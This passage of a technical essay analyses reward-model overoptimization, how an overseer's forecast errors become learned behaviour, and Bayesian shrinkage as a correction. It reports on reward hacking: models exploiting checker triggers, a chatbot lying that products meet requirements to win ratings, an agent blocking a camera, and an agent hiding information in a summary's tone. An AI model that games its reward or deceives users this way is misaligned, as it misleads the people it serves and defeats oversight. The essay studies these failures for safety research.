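The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models, which score a language model's responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. A reward model plays much the same role as an overseer's forecast, since developers use its score to select responses or train the language model. Measuring its errors normally requires many human judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward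 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference policy, the model before optimization. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

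- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimization.

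In the normal model, the true value of the choice is proportional to κ_N. Between N = 4 and N = 1,000, κ_N is very close to 1.3d, so the true value is almost linear in d. The best-of-N curve has a linear term, αd, and departs from that line by −βd².

Gao and colleagues interpret the terms similarly. They derive the reliability formula for a proxy with independent normal noise and note that, under this formula, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. They attribute the shortfall in the linear term to regressional Goodhart and most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on responses unlike those it was trained on. Extremal Goodhart is a plausible explanation for the decline, but the curves don't establish it. Gao and colleagues allow that noise of a different shape could also explain the decline, and heavy-tailed errors would have that effect.

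The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold standard was also a model, so it could not capture mistakes in human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a curve of the same shape for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

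### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any N. This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), so training on more comparisons raises the best gold score that selection can reach, but very slowly. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they are not enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M.

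Recent reinforcement learning results look milder than a rise and collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies of similar size and measured the results with two larger gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score levelled off, and in the main runs it fell from its peak by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues credit this to a training penalty that kept the models close to the reference policy.

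Most of the harm was therefore disappointment, with little actual decline in quality. Still, the results don't fit the normal model, in which overestimation makes up a constant share of the apparent gain however hard the agent selects. In one run that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so almost all of the later gain was overestimation. Under best-of-64, the share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

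These two studies tested small models and used other models as the standard of truth. Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so their results don't depend on a model's judgment of what is correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public collection of responses from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in one set of programming problems.

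In four of those six, selecting from all 32 responses clearly reduced accuracy. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. The other three did worse than random choice even with only two candidates. They lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of them, Nemotron-340B, was among the largest models tested, so size alone evidently did not prevent the problem. However, results from 2024 reward models are weak evidence of how common the problem is among the best current ones.

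A small change to a reward model's input can also cause a failure. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 8B reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both question and answer, selecting from more candidates caused no clear decline in accuracy. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by 6 points at 256. The decline nearly vanished when they kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the missing question was probably not the whole cause. Because the answers were the same in every case, an unfamiliar input format may have been enough to make the highest scores misleading.

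## How forecast errors become learned behaviour

When an agent makes a single choice, any forecast error can decide it, even one caused by a momentary lapse in the overseer's attention. In training, the agent faces similar choices thousands of times, and each score changes its behaviour only slightly. Errors that vary from one scoring to the next mostly cancel out, but recurring errors keep pushing the agent's behaviour in the same direction.

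### Which errors average out

An action's forecast error has two parts, e = δ + η. The persistent part, δ, recurs whenever an action has a given feature, such as leaving the restaurant's own website. It is positive when the overseer overrates actions with that feature and negative when the overseer underrates them. The other part, η, is random, varies each time the overseer scores an action, and averages zero.

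If the overseer scores the same kind of action n times, the average score is off by the persistent error δ plus leftover noise with standard deviation σ_η/√n. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with δ = 0.05 and σ_η = 0.2. The persistent error is hard to notice in any single score because the noise, which is redrawn each time, is typically about four times as large. After 400 scorings, the leftover noise is only about 0.01, so most of the error that still affects the agent is the persistent 0.05.

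How much of an overseer's error persists depends on how it produces its scores. A person's attention varies from day to day, and a language model that reasons from scratch each time may reach different conclusions about the same action. But a reward model with fixed weights always gives the same input the same score, so scoring that input again does not average out any of the error.

Some of a reward model's persistent error starts out as random noise in its training labels. Suppose developers collect 25 human scores for each of 1,000 features of actions, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average score for a feature will typically be off by about 0.04. A reward model that reproduces these averages will repeat the same errors however long training lasts. The largest overestimate among the 1,000 features will be about 3.24 × 0.04 = 0.13, and if the features are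 equally valuable, training will push the agent towards the feature with that overestimate. This is the optimizer's curse with features in place of actions. Collecting 100 scores per feature would halve the errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and persistent errors by adding each kind to a perfect checker. They trained two language models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the checker gave each answer a 1 or a 0. The checker scored finished answers rather than making forecasts, but a model can learn from a checker's errors in the same way as from forecast errors.

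In some runs, the checker accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejected as many correct ones. Training took longer but mostly ended at a similar accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word:

- With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every answer earned full marks, little pushed it to improve further, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.
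- With "python", the model learned to write something resembling Python code, followed by a made-up output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse even if the checker wrongly accepts very few answers at the start. The error becomes common only as the model learns to trigger it, so an accuracy test before training can miss the problem. But the models did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over answering normally.

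Persistent errors do less damage if the agent cannot produce the feature that triggers them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the checker's verdict on every answer to 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these errors still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without them. The verdicts on those questions were consistently wrong, but no habit of answering would have let the model benefit from this across all the questions.

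Random errors can also do harm, since a training run may end before they average out. In the same study by Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed verdicts. In another experiment, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model near its reference policy.

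### Constant optimism usually cancels

An overestimate shared by every action does not change a single choice, and it usually cancels in training too. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which change the probability of each sampled action in proportion to

f(a) − B,

where B is a baseline, typically the average score of several actions in the same situation. If the overseer adds 0.3 to every forecast, B also rises by 0.3 and the difference stays the same.

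Even without a baseline, a constant has no effect on average. Its expected contribution to the update is the constant multiplied by

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = 0,

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline is still useful because it removes the random variation that a constant would add to each update.

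Gupta and Joshi give a similar result for a checker that only accepts or rejects. If it accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, whatever their content, the average reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline cancels the first term. The factor in brackets reduces the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, so a checker that makes both errors 20% of the time gives a signal 60% as strong as a perfect one.

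Constant optimism does matter if the agent has another option that the overseer values differently. Suppose the agent can either continue with a difficult booking or stop and hand it back to the user. Continuing is worth 0.5, but the overseer forecasts 0.8. Stopping is worth 0.6, and the overseer knows this because the user can always phone the restaurant. For an agent that currently does each half the time, the difference f − B is:

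| Option | True value | Forecast | f − B with accurate forecasts | f − B with these forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The agent would learn to stop if the forecasts were accurate, but with the optimistic forecast it learns to continue, which loses 0.1 each time. Any overestimate of more than 0.1 in the value of continuing would have this effect, even if the overseer ranked all the ways of continuing correctly.

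MONA could create this situation whenever one option earns an immediate reward and another earns mostly approval. Suppose the agent can either finish a task now for a measured reward or keep working towards a better result that the overseer only predicts. An overseer that is optimistic about unfinished work will teach the agent to keep working.

### How much an error changes behaviour

Developers often add a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the reference policy, π₀. The agent then maximizes

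Σ π(a) f(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The first sum is the average forecast, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The constant β sets the penalty's strength and is unrelated to the β in the reward-model curves of Gao and colleagues.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a constant (a Lagrange multiplier). Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

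f(a) − β(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(a) gives log π₀(a) + f(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Therefore

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(f(a)/β).

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for optimal policies in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

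*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the formula for an agent that takes many steps. Each step's probability is again the reference probability times an exponential, but the exponent contains the step's long-run value instead of f. This value is calculated from the rewards that follow the step. MONA replaces it with the overseer's forecast, so the exponent includes any persistent error in the forecast.

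If the overseer overrates every action with some feature by δ, training multiplies the odds of those actions by exp(δ/β). For example, suppose that with accurate forecasts the agent would use outside reservation services in 10% of its actions, which is odds of 1 to 9. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 and the share rises to 45%. If the overseer underrates these services by 0.2 instead, the share falls to about 1.5%. A weaker penalty makes both effects larger:

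| β | Odds multiplied or divided by | Share if overrated by 0.2 | Share if underrated by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% | 0.2% |

The harm from a forecast error depends on the feature's true value. If outside services are 0.1 worse than the alternatives, the rise from 10% to 45% lowers the average true value by 0.035. If they are 0.1 better, the fall to 1.5% lowers it by less than 0.01, because the agent rarely used them. Underrating a common feature does more harm, because it has the same effect as overrating everything else. A good habit that would otherwise make up 90% of the agent's actions would drop to 55%.

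Pessimistic forecasts may not hurt performance if the agent has a substitute for the undervalued behaviour. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common format for displaying equations. The models stopped using the format and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker.

The exponential makes rare, large errors especially dangerous. Suppose an agent trained on accurate forecasts would click on a misleading advertisement once in 10,000 actions, and the overseer overrates this click by 0.8. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the click's share of actions from 0.01% to 23%. A real agent would first have to try the click often enough during training to learn that it scores well, so a short run might never reach that level.

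The same formula gives the expected disappointment after training. Suppose the true values and persistent errors of the reference policy's actions are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_δ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(x/β) leaves its shape unchanged and moves its mean by the variance divided by β. Training therefore increases

- the average true value by σ_v²/β
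- the average overestimate by σ_δ²/β.

The share of the apparent improvement that is real is σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_δ²). This is the reliability formula without the term for redrawn noise, because that noise doesn't change the average forecast of any action.

As a result, an overseer can be poor at judging a single choice but still provide a good training signal. With σ_v = 0.1, σ_δ = 0.05 and σ_η = 0.2, the reliability of one forecast is only 0.19, but over a long training run it is effectively 0.8. At β = 0.1, the agent's true performance rises by 0.1 and the overseer overestimates it by 0.025. If all the noise were persistent, as in a fixed reward model that was fitted to noisy labels, the reliability would stay at 0.19 however long the training lasted.

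### Why underestimates last longer

An overseer can improve its forecasts by comparing them with what happened after each action, although using these outcomes during training gives up some of the independence MONA relies on. The overseer will find overestimates more easily than underestimates this way, because the agent takes overrated actions often and underrated ones rarely.

In the example with β = 0.1, an agent that makes 1,000 choices will use an outside reservation service about 450 times if the overseer overrates these services, and about 15 times if it underrates them. If each attempt succeeds or fails with roughly even odds, the average outcome has a standard error of about 0.02 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. An overestimate of 0.2 would therefore be obvious, but an underestimate of the same size could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

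Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot-stove effect. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that first appear worse than they are, and especially against risky and novel ones. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a later review, uses restaurants as its example. People go back to restaurants they liked, so they can discover that they overrated one, but they rarely go back after an unlucky first meal.

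The bias can arise even if the learner only samples an option less after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive and once more otherwise. The average of all the payoffs then has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero 58.7% of the time.

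This happens because later payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more follow, and the expected overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more follows, and the expected overall average rises only to −2/3.

Denrell proves that the average is too low for any payoff distribution, as long as a better start leads to more tries. Taking the number of tries into account only partly solves the problem. Ideal Bayesian learners have correct beliefs on average, but if the payoffs and the prior are both normal, most finish below that average and a minority finish further above it. The bias shrinks as tries accumulate, but this happens slowly for an action that makes up 1.5% of an agent's behaviour.

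An overseer's pessimism about an option can produce regret without disappointment. Suppose an outside service is the best way to book, but the overseer underrates it. The agent clicks "Book" instead, the result matches the forecast, and the training record doesn't show that a better option was available. An overseer that checks only whether its forecasts came true would conclude that they are fine.

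Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner keeps trying options that look poor. But it also spends longer on options that really are poor. An overseer can avoid some of this wasted time by deliberately testing a few actions it rates badly, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

### Finding errors and causing them

In all these examples, the overseer's error exists before training, and the agent moves towards actions the overseer already overrates. An agent that communicates with the overseer can also cause new errors, for example by stating that a fully booked restaurant has a free table. MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to cause such errors, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

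The overseer can look for existing errors in advance by testing its forecasts on a collection of actions, but that test cannot cover errors that depend on arguments the agent has not yet made.

Some failures clearly involve existing errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Performance collapsed in five of ten training runs, mostly because the trained model settled on empty answers, which the judge accepted. An empty answer contains no argument to mislead the judge, so the judge must already have had this weakness.

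The best evidence on people's own predictions comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *RLHS* studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings provide the reward. Users often rate a conversation right after it ends, before they know whether the advice was good. The paper calls the user's expectation at that point the foresight value. Since this value depends on what the user believes after talking to the chatbot, the chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

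Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The customer asked questions and then bought one of the products or nothing. Liang and colleagues measured the result as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
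- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scored 1.

They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given immediately after the purchase. They trained the other on ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the buyer finding out that the television was not 8K. They named the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In both cases the ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

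Training on immediate ratings produced a large gap between customers' satisfaction and their results. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained this way by reinforcement learning reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met the customer's requirement when they did not. Training on hindsight ratings instead led to a lower average rating (0.41) but a higher utility (+0.18). A Llama-3-8B chatbot showed the same pattern when recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

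Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the first chatbot and ten used the second. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

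| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate here is how often people regretted their decision, judged by returns, rather than a difference in true value between two actions. The disappointment is the drop in rating from 3.74 to 2.65. Before they knew the outcome, users liked the two chatbots almost equally, although those who used the first would on average have done better to buy nothing. Users' initial ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the first chatbot.

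This is strong evidence that training on predictions can produce a chatbot that people rate well but that serves them badly. The exact figures deserve less weight. The 200 participants saw prepared replies in only ten scenarios, so the experiment sampled little of each chatbot's behaviour. Lying was also unusually profitable in the shop, because customers had no other way to check a product's features.

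The experiment does not separate selection from persuasion. The simulated customers may have preferred cheerful answers from the start, in which case training selected answers that appealed to an existing bias. The false claims about 8K resolution look more like persuasion, because they gave customers beliefs they would not otherwise have had. An experimenter could measure the two separately by having customers rate the same recommendations with and without the chatbot's descriptions.

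Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. In support of this, they found that true utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes. The argument applies to errors the chatbot causes by persuading the customer, but not to existing errors that training selects for. If the simulator consistently overrated one kind of product, training would still teach the chatbot to recommend it.

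### Why the MONA team prefers foresight

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason. They see RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters its user or repeats the user's views within a single reply. Showing the overseer an outcome, even a simulated one, can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as in the loan experiment, where the agent hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. They argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to keep using foresight and deal with single-step hacking in other ways, such as helping overseers evaluate actions better.

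The objection seems sound in principle, because RLHS has a similar weakness. The simulated customer reads the chatbot's message, makes a decision and receives an outcome, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by steering the customer towards any outcome that the rater overvalues. This did little harm in the shop because the simulated outcome revealed what mattered, which was whether the product met the requirement. It would be riskier in a long task where a bad outcome can look good. On the other hand, the shop results show how badly foresight can fail when the agent controls the information the forecast depends on, so MONA's overseer would need another source of that information.

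### Tests of MONA with imperfect forecasts

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of forecast errors in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

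The researchers created the forecasts by calculating the value of each position under a policy that does the task as intended, then adding normally distributed noise with mean zero. This noise was part of the value function that the agent optimized against, so the errors persisted and some positions stayed overrated throughout.

With accurate forecasts, the MONA agent learned the intended behaviour, but it did so less consistently as the forecasts became noisier. Letting the agent optimize its real rewards over more steps made up for poor forecasts, and even with large noise the researchers could find a number of steps at which it performed well without hacking. With too many steps, however, the hack returned, and an overseer who did not already know about the hack would have trouble finding the right number.

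When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, the MONA agent hacked more often than it did without a forecast. However, without a forecast the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. A bad enough forecast can therefore be worse for safety than none, as one would expect if the agent favours the actions whose values the forecast overestimates most.

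This noise was random, so it did not favour any kind of action. An overseer that overrated every move towards the camera would be a harder test. Farquhar and colleagues also point to their language-model experiments, where MONA still worked although the approval was incomplete. The score for writing test cases, for example, did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. If a forecast omits a feature, the exponential formula implies that the agent will use that feature roughly as much as the reference policy did, unless the feature is linked to something the overseer does score. This is much less harmful than a forecast that rewards the wrong thing.

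Further training can reverse learned behaviour. In another run in the same grid world, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it using MONA with accurate forecasts. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch.

In March 2026, Heath replaced these calculated forecasts with learned ones. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's moves. One predicted the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, the other the chance that it would lead to the hack, and the approval was the difference between them. The results for the best of these agents look poor next to the earlier ones:

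| | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, from runs of about a million training steps. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, roughly 650 times fewer, and most of Heath's configurations were run only once. The difference between 99.9% and 11.9% therefore does not measure the harm done by a learned forecast, since an agent with exact approval might also have failed after so little training.

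The absence of hacking is similarly weak evidence. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad. With more training, the same agent could learn to do the task or to exploit the classifiers' errors. None of Heath's runs went beyond 3,072 steps, too few to tell which would happen.

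## Shrinking forecasts towards a prior

An overseer that knows its highest forecasts tend to be too high can lower them before using them as rewards. Shrinkage moves each forecast towards a prior mean, the value the overseer would expect of such an action before examining it. It moves noisier forecasts further. Smith and Winkler recommended this in their 2006 paper.

### The posterior mean

In the normal model, Bayes' rule multiplies how common each true value is by how likely it is to produce the forecast:

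p(v | f) ∝ exp(−(v − m)²/2σ_v²) · exp(−(f − v)²/2σ_e²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in v, so the result is another normal distribution, with its mean at its peak. To find the peak, set the derivative of the logarithm to zero:

(m − v)/σ_v² + (f − v)/σ_e² = 0.

Solving for v gives the posterior mean,

g = m + ρ(f − m),

where m now serves as the prior mean and ρ is the reliability. The posterior standard deviation is σ_v√(1 − ρ).

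In the earlier example, where the mean is 50 points and the reliability is one half, a forecast of 75 shrinks to 62.5. The action's true value still varies around 62.5 with a standard deviation of about 7.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink*, point out that whether this estimate is biased depends on what one holds fixed. Actions truly worth 70 receive forecasts that average 70, but their shrunken forecasts average only 60. On the other hand, if the overseer collects all the actions it forecast at 70, their true values average 60, which is exactly the shrunken forecast. An overseer choosing an action knows the forecasts and not the true values, so it needs estimates that are right for a given forecast. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning".

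### Why the disappointment disappears

Write F for all the forecasts the overseer has made, and g_i = E[v_i | F] for the posterior mean of action i. Let c be the action with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof:

E[v_c − g_c] = E[E[v_c | F] − g_c] = E[g_c − g_c] = 0.

Once the overseer knows F, c and g_c are fixed. The chosen action's true value is uncertain, but its mean given F is g_c by definition. Choosing the highest g_i adds no bias because each g_i is already conditioned on everything the overseer used to choose. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large, as long as the overseer calculates g_i from the right model of them.

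A similar argument shows that the choice itself is as good as possible. Let j be the action that some other rule picks from the same forecasts, such as the action with the highest raw forecast. Then

E[v_c] − E[v_j] = E[g_c − g_j] ≥ 0,

because no action has a higher posterior mean than c.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that shrinkage only produces new estimates, which should have the same problem. The proof shows that they don't if the overseer has the right prior. If the prior is wrong, the objection still applies, because the agent will favour actions whose value the prior overstates.

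A very wide prior hardly changes the forecasts, but it still removes the disappointment if true values really are spread that widely. In that case, the best action nearly always has the highest forecast, and the raw forecasts need almost no correction. An overseer that assumes a wide spread when the actions are in fact similar will still be disappointed.

The proof also fails if the choice depends on something the model leaves out. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, a company that tests many different product changes and launches those with good results needs no correction beyond the posterior mean, but a company that tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests does need a further correction. An overseer would make the same mistake if it scored an action five times and treated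 the highest score as its only forecast. The proof would also fail if an agent proposed an action because it knew the overseer overrated that action.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every action has the same prior mean and reliability, g rises with f, so shrinkage keeps the actions in the same order. The booking example shows the effect, with an invented prior mean of 60 and a reliability of 0.5. The last column uses a prior mean of 40 for outside services, as if they had done worse than other actions in the past.

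| Action | True value | Forecast | Shrunk towards 60 | Outside service shrunk towards 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Book" | 80 | 76 | 68 | 68 |
| Go to the outside service | 70 | 84 | 72 | 62 |
| Click "Menu" | 55 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Fill in the contact form | 40 | 35 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

With a common prior mean, the disappointment falls from 14 points to 2, but the agent still goes to the outside service and the regret stays at 10. With separate prior means, the agent clicks "Book" and the regret falls to zero. *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2019) develops this idea by shrinking each estimate towards a prediction based on the option's features. The method relies more on the prediction when the noise is large compared with the variation that the features don't explain.

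When forecasts differ in reliability, shrinkage can also change which action the agent chooses. Suppose a familiar action has a reliability of 0.8 and an unfamiliar one has a reliability of 0.2, both with a prior mean of zero and values measured in units of σ_v. If the overseer forecasts 1.5 for the familiar action and 3 for the unfamiliar one, the posterior means are 1.2 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the familiar action. The unfamiliar action would need a forecast above 6 to have the higher posterior mean, and only about one unfamiliar action in 270 gets a forecast that high. Shrinking each forecast according to its reliability recovers the value that an agent loses by comparing raw forecasts with unequal noise.

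Even uniform shrinkage can change the outcome if the overseer compares a forecast with a fixed standard, such as the earlier rule that the best action must score at least 70. A raw forecast of 78 would pass, but with the numbers above it shrinks to 69, so the user would get the task back.

Uniform shrinkage also affects training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Replacing f with g in the exponential formula multiplies the forecast-dependent part of the exponent by ρ, so the agent behaves as if the penalty were β/ρ. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, raising an action's forecast by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 2.7 instead of 7.4, whether the 0.2 is an overestimate or a real advantage. A developer who halved β because the new rewards seemed too weak would completely undo the change. Changing β cannot cancel the effect of shrinking forecasts for unfamiliar actions more than for familiar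 ones.

### Estimating the prior from many forecasts

The overseer has to get the prior from somewhere. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from a large collection of similar estimates. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, describes three steps, which economists use to compare schools, employers and hospitals:

1. Estimate each option's value and the noise in that estimate.
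2. Use all the estimates to work out how the true values are distributed.
3. Treat that distribution as the prior and shrink each estimate accordingly.

For the second step, the simplest method subtracts the variance of the noise from the variance of the forecasts, which leaves the variance of the true values. This works if the noise is unrelated to the true values, because their variances then add. Suppose an overseer's forecasts have a variance of 5 and the overseer knows that the noise has a variance of 4. The true values then have a variance of 1, and the weight on each forecast is 1/5 = 0.2. If the forecasts average 2, a forecast of 7 shrinks to 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3.

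When forecasts are noisy, a small error in measuring the noise can change the weight a lot. If the noise variance were really 4.5, the correct weight would be 0.1, so underestimating the noise by about 10% would double the weight. The overseer also needs many forecasts to estimate the true variance precisely. With Walters's formula, the estimate of 1 has a standard error of 0.71 with 100 forecasts and 0.22 with 1,000.

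The usual methods also assume that an option's true value is unrelated to how noisy its estimate is. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, calls this assumption "empirically rejected" and lets the distribution of true values vary with the noise. An overseer may need to do the same. If unfamiliar actions were worth 1 less than familiar ones on average, the unfamiliar action with a forecast of 3 would have a posterior mean of −0.2 rather than 0.6.

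A famous theorem partly justifies shrinkage even for people who reject the idea of a prior. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that the obvious way of estimating several quantities at once is not the best, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple improvement. It shrinks N estimates towards any fixed point m by multiplying each one's distance from m by

1 − (N − 2)σ_e² / Σ(f_i − m)².

With many forecasts that have a variance of 5 around m and a noise variance of 4, this factor is also about 0.2. When at least three estimates have independent normal errors with the same known variance, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. Walters stresses that the true values need not be normally distributed.

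The theorem applies only to the total error across all the estimates, so shrinkage can still make an individual forecast less accurate, including the one for the best action. Suppose nine actions are worth 0, one is worth 5, and each forecast has a noise variance of 1. James–Stein shrinkage towards zero lowers the expected total squared error from 10 to about 8. But it also shrinks the best action's forecast to about 3.8 on average, which makes that forecast less accurate.

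Tweedie's formula avoids assuming any particular shape for the prior. Robbins first reported it in 1956, and Bradley Efron examined it as a remedy for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Let p(f) be the density of all the forecasts. With normal noise, its derivative is

p′(f) = p(f) · (E[v | f] − f)/σ_e²,

because moving f changes the likelihood of each possible v in proportion to v − f. Rearranging gives

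E[v | f] = f + σ_e² · d/df log p(f).

The overseer can therefore calculate the correction from a histogram of past forecasts if it knows the noise. Suppose σ_e is 10 points, and forecasts near 85 are half as common as forecasts near 75. The logarithm of the density falls by 0.69 over 10 points, so the correction at 80 is 100 × 0.069, or about 7 points, and the forecast shrinks to 73. The correction is downward because actions worth slightly less than 80 outnumber those worth slightly more, so a forecast of 80 is more likely to be too high than too low.

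Geneticists use the formula to correct the estimated effects of genetic variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version that estimates the density by dividing the estimates into bins of equal width. An overseer would have difficulty estimating the density around the highest forecasts, which are the ones that training selects, because it would have few past forecasts in that range.

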